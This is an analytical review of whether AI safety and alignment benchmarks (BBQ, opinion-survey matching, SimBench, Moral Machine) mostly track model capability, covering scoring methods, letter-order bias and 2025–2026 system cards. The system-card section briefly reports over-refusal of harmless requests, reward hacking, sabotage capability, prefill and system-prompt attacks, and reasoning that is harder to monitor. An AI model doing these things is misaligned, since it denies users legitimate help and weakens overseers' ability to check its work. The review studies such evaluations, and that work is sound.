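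For grant applications, Ren and colleagues offer no example at all, only the incentive.

### How a control condition became a safety score

*BBQ* (Parrish, Chen and colleagues, 2021) pairs each ambiguous question with a disambiguated version, whose text contains the answer. Ren and colleagues describe the disambiguated questions as a foil for the ambiguous ones, but they also test whether a stereotype, such as girls being bad at maths, can override an answer stated in the text. Parrish and colleagues found that it sometimes does. Overall, the models they tested were up to 3.4 percentage points more accurate when the right answer fitted the stereotype than when it didn't. For gender, the gap was over 5 points in most models.

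Overall accuracy hides the evidence of bias, which is the gap between a model's accuracy on stereotype-fitting questions and its accuracy on the others. The benchmark contains equal numbers of each, so a model that gets 94% of the stereotype-fitting questions and 86% of the others right would score 90% overall. A less biased model that gets 85% of both right would score 85%.

Accuracy is incomplete on the ambiguous questions too, so Parrish and colleagues added a bias score:

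bias score = (1 − accuracy) × (2 × share of stereotyped answers − 1)

The share is calculated from the answers that name a person, all of which are wrong here. A model with 80% accuracy whose mistakes follow the stereotype three times out of four gets 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10. A model with 70% accuracy whose mistakes go either way equally often gets 0. In the BBQ results, stronger models' mistakes followed the stereotype more often. The most accurate model, UnifiedQA, scored 77.8% on BBQ as a whole, and about 76% of its errors on ambiguous questions followed the stereotype. The figures for the least accurate, RoBERTa-Base, were 61.4% and 56%.

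Parrish and colleagues warned that a low bias score doesn't prove a model is unbiased, and promised to repeat the warning whenever they released the data. Three years later, *Gemma* (Mesnard, Hardin and colleagues, 2024), a report on Google's open models, listed accuracy on both kinds of question among ten safety benchmarks. Gemma 1.1 7B scored 85.08 on the disambiguated questions, where accuracy correlates with capability at 76.8%, and a Mistral model of the same size scored 84.45. On the ambiguous questions, Gemma 1.1 7B scored 86.06 and the Mistral model scored 97.53, which means the Gemma model made more than five times as many mistakes.

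The report concludes that Gemma models outperform competitors on six standard safety benchmarks. Since the Mistral model leads on four of the ten, the six apparently include the disambiguated questions.

Google kept the practice for the next generation. *Gemma 2* (2024) gives these results, among others, under the heading of safety:

| Benchmark | 2.6B | 9B | 27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBQ, disambiguated | 69.31 | 82.67 | 86.94 |
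| BBQ, ambiguous | 83.20 | 88.58 | 85.99 |
| Winogender | 52.91 | 79.17 | 77.22 |
| TruthfulQA | 43.72 | 50.27 | 51.60 |
| Average toxicity (lower is better) | 8.16 | 8.25 | 8.84 |

The largest model beats the smallest on four of the five rows. The two biggest gains, 24 points on Winogender and 18 on the disambiguated questions, are on the two bias tests that Ren and colleagues single out as open to safetywashing. The middle-sized model does best on the ambiguous questions, and toxicity gets slightly worse as the models grow. Three models can't establish a trend, but size alone might explain much of the improvement that a reader could credit to Google's safety work.

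### Which benchmarks recent releases report

*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* records which of its own 56 benchmarks appeared in eleven commercial releases:

| Release | Developer | Date | Benchmarks from the audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | OpenAI | March 2026 | MMLU-Pro |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google DeepMind | February 2026 | MMLU |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Anthropic | February 2026 | BBQ accuracy, MMLU |
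| Grok 4.20 Beta | xAI | February 2026 | none listed |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic | February 2026 | BBQ accuracy, MMLU |
| GPT-5.2 | OpenAI | December 2025 | MMLU |
| Grok 4.1 | xAI | November 2025 | a sycophancy test, WMDP |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google DeepMind | November 2025 | MMLU |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | DeepSeek | August 2025 | MMLU |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | August 2025 | BBQ accuracy, MMLU |
| Qwen3 | Alibaba | April 2025 | none listed |

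BBQ accuracy appears in three releases. It was the only bias benchmark in two of them, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5, while Claude Opus 4.6 had one other. Desai and colleagues say it is "often" the only bias benchmark in recent releases, which overstates a count of two out of eleven. The finding is still worrying because the same audit found that BBQ accuracy correlates more with reasoning scores than with other bias scores.

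The table covers only benchmarks in the audit's sample, so it understates how much safety testing developers publish. Many developers now rely on tests they built themselves. Outsiders can't run these private tests on a panel of other companies' models, so it is harder for them to check how much the tests overlap with general capability.

### System cards in 2026

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 shows how wide the range of reported safety evaluations has become. It covers safeguards against misuse, users' wellbeing, honesty and the safety of agents, and its alignment assessment includes both reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the task as intended) and the capability for sabotage. Because reward hacking is a propensity rather than a capability, one would expect it to relate to scale differently than the capability for sabotage does.

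Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 compares the model with its predecessor, Sonnet 4.6, and with the more capable Opus and Mythos models. Sonnet 5 does better than Sonnet 4.6 on most alignment measures, including resistance to misuse, but falls short of Opus and Mythos. Anthropic calls the improvements in hallucination and sycophancy marked. Sonnet 5 is slightly more susceptible than Sonnet 4.6 to harmful system prompts (the standing instructions that a business gives a model) and to prefill, where someone writes the start of the model's reply for it. In Anthropic's coding tool, it refuses malicious cybersecurity requests much more reliably but also refuses more harmless ones.

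Neither comparison separates the effect of safety work from that of capability. Sonnet 5 is newer and more capable than Sonnet 4.6, and the models that score higher than Sonnet 5 on alignment are more capable than it is. A capability-matched comparison would need an older model of about equal capability, or a trend from earlier models. Suppose a developer's last two models had capability scores of 50 and 60 and safety scores of 60% and 66%. If the trend continued, a new model with a capability score of 70 would have a safety score of 72%. If it scored 75% instead, 3 of the 9 percentage points gained would be differential progress. Two earlier models are too few to establish a reliable trend, but a large developer has many more.

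Anthropic takes capability into account when it judges overall risk. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 bases its argument partly on the claim that the model is no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which the company had already assessed as posing very low alignment risk. This is a sensible way to estimate the limit on how much harm a model might do, but it doesn't show how much of a safety score comes from capability.

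A model with better scores can also pose a higher risk. Anthropic rates the alignment risk of Sonnet 5 as very low but higher than that of previous Sonnet models, even though it improved on most measures. In *Claude Opus 4.8*, Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who reviews system cards, explains a similar rating for that model by saying that alignment techniques are improving but capabilities are improving faster. For example, if a new model misbehaves half as often but does ten times as much damage each time, the expected harm is five times as large.

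OpenAI's documents for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, also report mixed results. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) calls Astra the company's first model to reach the Critical level of cybersecurity capability and describes stronger protections against harmful actions. *GPT 6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next*, a critical review on LessWrong, accepts that Astra resists jailbreaks better than its predecessors and handles browsing and workplace tasks more responsibly. But eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that OpenAI found the model's written reasoning substantially harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's, largely in adversarial tests.

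Scores are hard to compare over time, even within one company. Less than three weeks after the release, OpenAI (2026) noted in Astra's system card that it had updated some of the alignment evaluations and put the results on the new versions in an appendix. Anyone comparing a later model with Astra has to check which version each score comes from. Comparing companies is even harder because they publish such different amounts. Mowshowitz contrasts Anthropic's 150 pages on Claude Opus 4.5 with Google's brief overview for Gemini 3 Pro, though he complains in *Claude Opus 4.5* that both mention tests without giving the results.

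### The case for raw scores

Developers have a good reason to publish safety scores without adjusting them for capability. Someone who asks a model about a drug dose needs a correct answer, whether it results from safety training or the model's size. A hospital choosing between two models should care how often each one makes a dangerous mistake. The adjustment matters instead for judging differential progress.

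This defence applies only to tests that measure the property users care about. A higher score on BBQ's disambiguated questions means a model reads more accurately, which is useful, but it offers little reassurance to a job applicant worried about discrimination.

System cards also serve a diagnostic purpose. Some disclose that a model has become more susceptible to harmful system prompts or harder to monitor, which a pure advertisement would be unlikely to mention. In the card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic says it is more uncertain after incidents involving its models' behaviour in cybersecurity evaluations. Such admissions are useful to outside researchers, and requiring every score to prove differential progress might discourage developers from publishing them.

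The claims on launch pages are harder to defend. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* introduces the model as "the world's most intelligent and aligned model", although the model's results moved in different directions. The LessWrong review objects that both OpenAI and Anthropic drew broad conclusions about alignment from tests of everyday use. That objection seems right, and it would hold even if the scores were uncorrelated with capability, because good behaviour on ordinary tasks is weak evidence about how a model will act in rare, high-stakes situations.

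## How agreement with surveyed opinion is scored, and what distorts the score

Opinion poll questions have no right answers, unlike the questions in most safety benchmarks that developers report, so researchers score a model by comparing the distribution of its answers with that of a population. The score also depends on how well the model handles a list of lettered options.

### From opinion poll to benchmark

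Santurkar and colleagues built their dataset, OpinionQA, from 15 polls that the Pew Research Center ran in the United States between 2017 and 2021. It has 1,498 multiple-choice questions on topics from gun ownership to automation. Thousands of people answered each poll, so the researchers could work out how people responded across the whole sample and within each of 60 groups, such as Democrats, Catholics or people aged 65 and over.

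Santurkar and colleagues gave each question to nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs, with the options lettered A, B, C and so on. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, so they could read off the probability of each letter instead of asking the same question many times. They left out the option of refusing to answer and rescaled the rest to add up to 1. Suppose a model gives A a probability of 0.24, B 0.24, C 0.09 and D 0.03. These add up to 0.60, and dividing each by 0.60 gives 40%, 40%, 15% and 5%. The remaining 0.40 went to tokens that weren't answers. The researchers checked how much probability the letters received and considered it reasonable, at 30% or more on average. That threshold is fairly low, because a model's "opinion" could be based on less than a third of its probability.

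To compare the model with the population, they use the Wasserstein distance, the least work it takes to turn one distribution into the other. Moving 10% of the answers by two options counts as 0.20. With N options, the largest possible distance is N − 1, so the score for one question is

alignment = 1 − W / (N − 1)

where W is the distance. A model's representativeness is the average of this score over all the questions. It would be 1 if the model matched the population perfectly on every question.

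Here is an invented question about how much people trust their local newspaper:

| | A great deal | A fair amount | Not much | Not at all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population | 20% | 40% | 30% | 10% |
| Model | 40% | 40% | 15% | 5% |

For ordered options, W is the sum of the gaps between the running totals. The population's totals are 20%, 60% and 90%, and the model's are 40%, 80% and 95%. The gaps are 0.20, 0.20 and 0.05, so W is 0.45 and the alignment is 1 − 0.45/3 = 0.85.

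By this measure, all nine models matched the American public less well than even the least typical of the 60 groups did.

*Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) compares a single Anthropic model's answers with each country's survey responses. Its dataset, GlobalOpinionQA, has 2,203 questions from Pew's Global Attitudes surveys and 353 from the World Values Survey.

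Their score is 1 minus the Jensen–Shannon distance, which compares the two distributions option by option and ignores the order of the options. If everyone in a country trusts the newspaper "a great deal", a model that always answers "a fair amount" scores 0.67 on the OpinionQA measure, and one that always answers "not at all" scores 0. The Jensen–Shannon measure gives both models the same score, so it is less suitable for ordered scales, but it also works for questions whose options have no order.

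### Models that answer by letter

Some models hardly respond to the content of a survey question. Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, put 25 questions from the American Community Survey to 43 models ranging from 110 million to 175 billion parameters. The US Census Bureau runs this survey every year, and its 2019 data cover about 3.2 million people.

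People's real answers to some of these questions, such as their sex, are almost evenly split. Answers to others, such as whether they gave birth in the past year, are lopsided. But a base model's answers were spread about equally widely on both kinds of question, which suggested that something other than the questions' content was driving them.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tested whether models respond to the content of the options or to their letters by repeating each question with the options in different orders. They used every possible order for most questions, and up to 50 for OpenAI's models because of the cost. The letters stayed in alphabetical order, so a model that responded only to the content would choose each letter equally often overall. Every model showed a substantial bias involving the letter A, strongest in models with a few billion parameters or fewer. Reversing the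 options on the question about sex could make GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, seem to represent a mostly female population instead of a mostly male one.

The researchers suspected that small models favour A because English sentences often begin with it. When they replaced the label B with I, which is even more common at the start of a sentence, small models favoured I. Labels such as R, S and N somewhat reduced the bias towards particular letters, but made the models more sensitive to the position of the options.

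The researchers average a model's answers over all orders of the options and call the result its adjusted response. For base models, this was close to uniform (an equal share for every option) regardless of the question or the model's size. A model that ignores the content and always picks A would also get a uniform adjusted response, because each answer is listed first equally often. On a four-option question, each answer would get 25%. A uniform adjusted response therefore doesn't show that a model holds balanced views.

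Chat-style models trained to follow instructions varied more from question to question, but their adjusted responses were not consistently closer to the census. GPT-4 came closest, though it was closer to the census than to a uniform distribution on only 6 of the 25 questions.

The census questions are an odd test of opinion. They ask about a person the prompt doesn't describe, so an even split is a sensible reply to "What is this person's sex?" But Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues repeated the experiment on the opinion surveys behind OpinionQA and GlobalOpinionQA, leaving out OpenAI's models. The answers of every model they tested were closer to a uniform distribution than to the answers of any of the American groups or national populations.

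### Why an even spread scores well

A program that gave every option 25% on the newspaper question would have running totals of 0.25, 0.50 and 0.75. These differ from the population's totals by 0.05, 0.10 and 0.15, so the program's alignment would be 1 − 0.30/3 = 0.90. This is higher than the 0.85 of the model in the example, although the program uses no information about newspapers or people. The program would also score higher on the Jensen–Shannon measure with base-2 logarithms, at 0.80 against the model's 0.78.

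How well the program does depends entirely on the population. The table compares it with a program that always answers "a great deal", using the OpinionQA measure and invented populations:

| Population's answers, from "a great deal" to "not at all" | Uniform answers | Always "a great deal" |
|---|---|---|
| Divided: 30%, 20%, 20%, 30% | 0.97 | 0.50 |
| Mixed: 20%, 40%, 30%, 10% | 0.90 | 0.57 |
| Mostly agreed: 80%, 15%, 4%, 1% | 0.59 | 0.91 |

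Entropy is the usual measure of how evenly answers are spread. Scaled to the number of options, it is 1 for a uniform distribution and 0 if everyone agrees. The divided population has an entropy of 0.99, and the one that mostly agrees has 0.46. A model that answers almost uniformly will appear most aligned with whichever groups have the highest entropy.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found this pattern, and it is a simple explanation for some of the OpinionQA results. Santurkar and colleagues reported that base models were most aligned with moderates, people on low incomes, and Protestants or Catholics, and suggested that the models had learned from similar pools of internet writers. But these groups' answers are also the closest to uniform within their categories (politics, income and religion). The models represented people aged 65 and over and widowed people poorly, and these groups'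 answers are the furthest from uniform within age and marital status. The composition of the training data may still matter, but these scores are weak evidence that it does.

Some models put almost all their probability on one answer. In the OpinionQA study, OpenAI's text-davinci-003, which was trained on human feedback, typically put more than 99% on a single option. When asked whether a good democracy or a strong economy is more important, the model that Durmus and colleagues tested gave the economy a probability of 1.35%, while 41.2% of Americans and 83.08% of Russians chose it.

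How evenly people's answers are spread can also distort the score. *Hypothesis Testing for Quantifying LLM-Human Misalignment in Multiple Choice Settings* (2025) examined GPT-3.5-Turbo when it was told to answer as a member of various groups. The more evenly people's answers to a question were spread, the more groups the model failed to match. A published alignment score should therefore come with the scores of two baselines, one that spreads its answers evenly across the options and one that always picks a single option, since either pattern may explain the result.

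### What this does to the capability question

Suppose a small model always answers A, and a larger one ignores the letters but has no view about newspapers, so it gives each option 25%. On the original question, the small model scores 0.57 and the large one 0.90. Neither model has an opinion, so the 0.33 difference reflects only the larger model's greater skill at multiple-choice tests.

Real models show some signs of this. Before averaging over the orders of the answer options, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that larger base models spread their answers more evenly, roughly in proportion to the logarithm of model size, whatever the question was about. MMLU and many other capability tests also use lettered options. A model that gets better at handling them could therefore score higher on both the capability test and the opinion test, making the scores correlate for reasons unrelated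 to opinions.

In *Survey Response Generation*, Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues (2025) provide more direct evidence. They had open models predict how individual Americans and Germans, described in the prompt, would answer political surveys. They then changed the order of the options and whether the options had letters, and measured how consistent the predictions were using Fleiss's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

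| How the model answered | 1–3 billion parameters | 7–8 billion | 32–70 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had to choose one option in a fixed format | 0.18 | 0.49 | 0.74 |
| Wrote freely, then classified its own text | 0.20 | 0.54 | 0.76 |
| First-token probabilities, as in OpinionQA | 0.34 | 0.23 | 0.27 |

Larger models were far more stable when they had to commit to an answer. But with OpinionQA's method, agreement was low at every size and didn't rise as models grew. Controlling for self-consistency could therefore have quite different effects depending on how researchers collected the answers.

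Averaging over the orders of the answer options removes the advantage that large models get from handling the options better. It also removes most of the differences between models, at least among base models. If every model's adjusted response is nearly uniform, their scores differ only because the surveyed populations differ, so the scores reflect the respondents instead of the model. A correlation between such scores and capability would mean little, whether high or low. Controlling for capability wouldn't help, because the scores wouldn't measure the models' opinions.

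This conclusion is less secure for large models with instruction training. On the Pew questions, three such models, Llama 2 70B Chat and two Llama 3 models, didn't follow the entropy pattern before adjustment. They had also used the most training computation. On the census questions, instruction training brought answers closer to the real ones only in the larger models. The newest models tested were GPT-4 and Llama 3, so later models may well give answers that depend more on the content of the questions.

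The most representative of the nine models in OpinionQA was the smallest, OpenAI's ada, with 350 million parameters, so larger models didn't always score higher there either.

### Free text, rewording and the ranking of models

People rarely ask a chatbot to answer by picking a lettered option. *Are LLMs (Really) Ideological?* (2025) cites a 2024 experiment by Röttger and colleagues in which models gave substantively different answers to a political questionnaire when they had to choose an option than when they could write freely. Some researchers have therefore moved away from forced choice. *Only a Little to the Left* (2025), for example, takes items from the World Values Survey, lets models answer in their own words and uses a classifier to identify the stance of each answer.

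It isn't clear which way forced choice distorts the results. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, contrasts the drift towards uniform answers in the census study with work by Kabir and colleagues, who found that cultural alignment effects became stronger without closed options. It also mentions research that found multiple-choice and open answers fairly consistent.

*The One-Word Census* (2026) suggests how both findings could be right. It asked 105 models to name a member of each of 96 categories, once in a single word and once with no length limit. When the category was trees, 94% of the one-word answers were "oak", as were 95% of the unrestricted ones. But a model's tendency to give unusual answers correlated at only 0.58 between the two formats. These questions didn't ask for opinions, but the same could easily happen in surveys. A finding about models in general might hold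 in both formats while the ranking of individual models changes, and a correlation with capability depends on that ranking.

The way a model's answers are generated can change the result even when the questions stay the same. In *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, Libovický (2026) put 143 World Values Survey questions to four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. One of his measures rescales all answers to run from 0 to 1, then averages the squared difference between the model's answer and a country's mean answer. On this measure, the United States and Britain differ by 0.009, and Germany and Iran differ by 0.069.

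Libovický measured the distance between a Mistral model's answers and Americans' answers, using a prompt that had the model explain its reasoning first. When he sampled its replies at random, the distance was 0.022, about the same as between some pairs of Western countries. When he used only the most probable wording, it was 0.188, far more than between Germans and Iranians.

Libovický concludes that short answers make models look less aligned than they are. On American data, this holds for the sampled replies of three of his models. But EuroLLM looked more aligned with short answers, as its distance was 0.059 with a bare score and 0.125 with reasoning.

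He also points out that people's answers to different questions are correlated. For example, people who want religion to play a larger role in society may be more likely to say that mothers of young children should stay at home. A model could match the average answer to both questions and miss this link. Libovický therefore compared the correlations between answers. On this measure, the Mistral setup that had looked so close to Americans was 1.62 away from them, while the distances between human populations ranged from 0.64 to 0.95.

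Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found a similar problem when they had models fill in whole census questionnaires. A simple classifier could tell the models' responses from real ones with more than 90% accuracy.

### Describing a distribution and sampling from it

A model may be able to describe accurately how a group's answers are distributed without being able to answer in the same proportions. In *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024) demonstrate this with a biased coin. They gave a model the probability of heads and prompted it to simulate a flip. The probabilities it assigned to "H" and "T" were far from the ones in the prompt, but it could give the correct probabilities and write a plausible sequence of 30 flips.

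They then asked five models to answer survey questions as groups such as Democrats or women. They also included ratings of how likely people were to read various books, to cover opinions that are less political. They measured the error by total variation, which is half the sum of the differences between the two sets of shares. In the newspaper example, the differences are 0.20, 0, 0.15 and 0.05, so the error is 0.20. Lower is better:

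| | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| States the percentages | 0.291 | 0.229 |
| Writes 30 answers in a row | 0.318 | 0.278 |
| Probabilities of the letters | 0.455 | 0.550 |

When the researchers read the letter probabilities, the method OpinionQA uses, both models did worse than a uniform distribution, which has an error of 0.363. GPT-4 does better than GPT-3.5 when scored on stated percentages but worse when scored on letter probabilities. A researcher could therefore report that alignment rises with capability, or that it falls, from the same two models and questions. Flattening GPT-4's letter probabilities with a temperature adjustment cut its error to 0.273, so much of the problem was overconfidence.

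Meister and colleagues call the difference between describing and sampling the knowledge-to-simulation gap:

gap = (error when writing answers / error when stating percentages) − 1

For GPT-4, this is 0.278/0.229 − 1, or about 21%, compared with 9% for GPT-3.5 and 44% for Anthropic's Claude Opus. Some of the gap comes from the method, because even a perfect sampler would have an average error of 0.115 with only 30 answers.

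*BehaviorBench* (2026) reports that most newer general-purpose models still describe a population's responses more accurately than they reproduce them through repeated sampling. Models that are better at one task are usually better at the other. The main exceptions are models built for behavioural research. One of these, Centaur-70B, came second at sampling and last at describing.

A common failure in sampling is that the answers bunch together, which *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025) calls "variance collapse." In one experiment on business decisions, it found that people's choices covered a wide range while the models' choices fell on a few values. *Speak vs. Know* (2026) examines a more basic disagreement between the answer a model describes as a group's most popular and the answer to which it assigns the highest probability.

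Asking for percentages is a good way to find out what a model knows about a group. But it makes the score more like a knowledge test, so we should expect the score to correlate more strongly with capability. The score is also weak evidence of the model's default alignment.

### The case for keeping surveys

Santurkar and colleagues point out that people are also sensitive to the wording and order of questions, and that Pew keeps ordered options in order because the order carries meaning. Averaging over scrambled orders therefore tests models on versions of the question that no respondent saw. This is a reasonable objection to scrambling scales that run from "a great deal" to "not at all", but it doesn't explain why models tend to choose the letter A, or why they behave the same way on census questions whose options have no natural order.

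It is also unclear whether models are sensitive in the same way as people. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026) cites work by Tjuatja and colleagues in which models generally did not show human biases when the wording changed. Libovický cites a later study by Rupprecht and colleagues that found human-like sensitivities.

Santurkar and colleagues also repeated their analysis with shuffled options. Scores fell slightly, but the ranking of the models and the groups they matched best stayed largely the same. This is useful evidence, but weaker than averaging over many orders, because they used only one random order per question. A model that always picks A would still put all its probability on one answer. The shuffling also brought the four base models closer together. Their scores for agreement with political moderates ran from 0.792 to 0.822 in the original order and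 from 0.800 to 0.811 in the shuffled one. The larger difference between base models and most models trained with human feedback remained, so not all of the variation comes from the order of the options.

Closed questions have practical advantages too. *Framing the Narrative* (2026), a study of political language, keeps a five-point scale because it allows direct comparison, and adds free-text answers because they are closer to how people use chatbots. Someone or something has to interpret the free text, which introduces other errors.

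Ahnert and colleagues compared eight ways of getting answers from models across 32 million simulated responses. Methods that restricted the model to valid options did best overall. Free writing did better than first-token probabilities but generally no better than the restricted methods, and it took far more computation. Stated percentages best matched the distribution of answers within groups. These results support using closed answers to measure simulation ability, which is how well a model predicts what people described in the prompt would say. They give weaker support for using closed answers to measure default alignment, where the prompt describes nobody.

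Libovický wants to keep the surveys but change the procedure. He recommends letting models reason first, sampling dozens of replies and reporting several measures, including one for how answers to different questions are related. Durmus and colleagues had already acknowledged in a footnote that the surveys were not designed for language models and have limited validity as a test of them. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues also see potential in public surveys as a benchmark, but they object to treating the probabilities a model assigns to a few answer letters as if they were the answers of a population.

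## Whether agreement with human judgements rises with model size

The main evidence comes from four studies that compare models of different sizes with large sets of human answers. In all four, larger models generally come closer to the human answers, but the studies don't all measure the same thing. SimBench and a study based on the World Values Survey test how well models predict people's answers, which is a skill. In the other two, which use dilemmas from an experiment called the Moral Machine, the model makes its own choice, so the results are better evidence about default alignment.

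### SimBench and the skill of predicting people

*SIMBENCH* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) combines 20 existing datasets of human answers into one benchmark. The datasets include opinion polls (such as OpinionQA and GlobalOpinionQA), personality questionnaires, moral dilemmas, choices between gambles, factual questions and ratings of how funny a joke is. The respondents come from more than 130 countries. One part has 7,167 test cases about broad populations, such as American workers on a crowdsourcing site, and the other has 6,343 about narrower groups, such as people aged 30 to 49.

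The prompt describes a group of people and asks chat models what percentage of the group would choose each option. For base models, the researchers read the probabilities of the answer letters instead. They measure the error by total variation and compare it with the error of a uniform answer:

score = 100 × (1 − model's error / uniform answer's error)

A perfect prediction scores 100, and a model that does no better than an even spread scores 0. In the newspaper example from the previous section, the population's answers were 20%, 40%, 30% and 10%. An even spread of 25% per option has an error of 0.20. The model that answered 40%, 40%, 15% and 5% has the same error, so it would score 0. An estimate of 25%, 40%, 25% and 10% has an error of 0.05 and would score 75. In practice, Hu and colleagues divide by the average uniform error over a whole dataset, because the uniform error for a single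 question is zero when people split exactly evenly.

They tested 45 models with up to 405 billion parameters. The best, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.8, and ten models scored below 0. These are the results for three families, with sizes in billions of parameters:

| Family | Sizes | Scores |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, chat | 3, 7, 14, 32, 72 | −12.0, 6.4, 20.8, 23.8, 27.6 |
| Llama 3.1, chat | 8, 70, 405 | −0.2, 16.6, 28.4 |
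| Gemma 3, chat | 4, 12, 27 | −1.9, 18.6, 18.3 |
| Qwen2.5, base | 0.5, 1.5, 3, 7, 14, 32, 72 | −3.0, 5.3, 8.8, 8.8, 11.9, 12.3, 13.3 |
| Llama 3.1, base | 8, 70 | 4.1, 1.2 |
| Gemma 3, base | 1, 4, 12, 27 | −16.2, −0.7, 7.7, 5.5 |

Hu and colleagues call the trend log-linear, meaning each tenfold increase in size adds about the same number of points. The Llama chat models fit this well. Their scores rise about 18 points per tenfold increase between 8 and 70 billion parameters, and about 16 between 70 and 405 billion. The Qwen chat models fit it badly, rising about 49 points per tenfold increase between 3 and 14 billion parameters but only 10 between 14 and 72 billion. The two largest Gemma chat models are level, and the larger Llama base model scores lower than the smaller one.

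Part of the steep rise among small chat models probably comes from learning to write sensible percentages, rather than from knowing more about people. A model that knew nothing about the respondents could score about 0 by giving every option the same percentage, but the Qwen chat model with 3 billion parameters scores −12, so it presumably lacks this skill. Between 3 and 72 billion parameters, the Qwen chat models gain almost 40 points, while the base models, which don't have to write percentages, gain 4.5.

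The total score also hides large differences between tasks. The best models did well on ordinary survey questions and less well on moral dilemmas and gambles. On ratings of jokes, belief in conspiracies and a questionnaire about manipulativeness, even these models often did worse than a uniform answer.

### Eight models and five capability tests

Hu and colleagues found published results for eight models on five capability benchmarks and computed each benchmark's Pearson correlation with the SimBench score. Fisher's approximation gives a rough 95% interval for each correlation. For the highest, 0.94, z is 1.74 and the standard error is 1/√5, or 0.45, which gives an interval of 0.70 to 0.99.

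| Capability benchmark | Correlation with SimBench | Rough 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU | 0.94 | 0.70 to 0.99 |
| GPQA Diamond, a subset of GPQA | 0.86 | 0.40 to 0.97 |
| IFEval | 0.79 | 0.18 to 0.96 |
| Chatbot Arena | 0.71 | 0.01 to 0.94 |
| Competition mathematics | 0.48 | −0.34 to 0.88 |

The correlation with MMLU-Pro is strong even at the bottom of its interval, which is about as high as the average correlation between two capability tests in the 2024 study. The ranking of the five benchmarks by correlation is much less certain. Hu and colleagues infer that simulating people depends more on broad knowledge than on specialised skills such as mathematics. That is plausible, but with eight models, one or two unusual ones could account for the difference between the benchmarks.

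We should expect a test of simulation ability to correlate strongly with knowledge, so the correlation of 0.94 doesn't expose a flaw in SimBench, whose designers present it as a test of a capability. But a higher SimBench score isn't evidence that a model shares people's values, because a model could predict a population's prejudices very accurately without having them.

Longer reasoning hardly helped. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score fell from 40.8 to 39.5 when it could reason before answering, and GPT-4.1's fell from 34.6 to 33.1 when the prompt told it to think step by step. OpenAI's o4-mini gained about one point from more reasoning effort. Hu and colleagues suggest that deliberation makes the predictions too rational, because people often answer by rule of thumb. Deliberation may also be unable to supply facts about a population that the model never learned.

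### The Moral Machine and a model's own choices

The Moral Machine is an online experiment about a self-driving car whose brakes fail. In one scenario, the car can drive on and kill three elderly people crossing on a red light, or swerve into a barrier and kill its passengers (a man, a woman and a boy). People in 233 countries made 40 million such decisions.

In *The Moral Machine Experiment on Large Language Models*, Takemoto (2023) gave written versions of these dilemmas to GPT-3.5, GPT-4, PaLM 2 and Llama 2 and asked which outcome is better for autonomous driving. The prompt doesn't name a population, so the answers measure default alignment.

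The scenarios vary nine factors, including the potential victims' age, their number and whether they are humans or pets. For each factor, the analysis estimates how much it changes the chance of being spared, averaged over all the other circumstances. In people's decisions, the effect of being human instead of a pet is about 0.6, and the effect of being a pedestrian instead of a passenger is about 0.1. The distance between a model and people combines the gaps on all nine factors:

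D = √(sum of (model's effect − people's effect)²)

If a model matched people on seven factors and was off by 0.3 and 0.4 on the other two, its distance would be √(0.09 + 0.16) = 0.5.

Two hypothetical models make the distances easier to interpret. The first chooses by tossing a coin, so all its effects are zero. *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* (bin Ahmad and Takemoto, 2024) gives human effects for eight of the factors, and on those figures the coin-tossing model is about 1.1 away from people. The second model ignores age (a human effect of 0.5), social status (0.3), fitness (0.2) and gender (0.1), but matches people on everything else. Its distance is √(0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04 + 0.01), or 0.62.

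Many people would endorse the second model's principle, and Germany's ethics code for automated driving calls for equal treatment regardless of demographic factors. The measure still counts the model as misaligned, because participants in the experiment preferred to spare the young, the fit and those of high status. A smaller distance therefore means closer agreement with these participants, who were mostly from Western countries, and not necessarily better moral judgement.

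#### Size and version in 52 models

By 2024, bin Ahmad and Takemoto had results for 52 models. Among the open models, whose sizes are public, size and distance from human judgements had a rank correlation of −0.54, so larger models tended to agree more with people. The median distance was 1.2 for all open models, but 0.9 for both the open models with more than 10 billion parameters and the closed commercial models. The commercial models' advantage therefore disappeared when the small open models were left out.

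The study also compares successive versions of models of about the same size, and here the pattern breaks down:

| Successive versions | Distances from people |
|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B, Llama 3.1 8B | 1.1, 0.8, 1.6 |
| Gemma 2B, Gemma 1.1 2B, Gemma 2 2B | 1.1, 1.2, 2.0 |
| Llama 3 70B, Llama 3.1 70B, Llama 3.3 70B | 0.7, 0.7, 0.8 |

Llama 3 8B has a much higher 2024 capabilities score than Llama 2 7B, and its judgements are also closer to people's. But the next version's judgements are twice as far from people's as Llama 3 8B's, although it was presumably at least as capable. Similarly, the distance from human judgements was 0.6 to 0.8 for OpenAI's GPT-4 versions, but 0.9 to 1.0 for most of the newer GPT-4o and o1 models. If capability drove agreement with people on these dilemmas, newer versions should have agreed with people more consistently.

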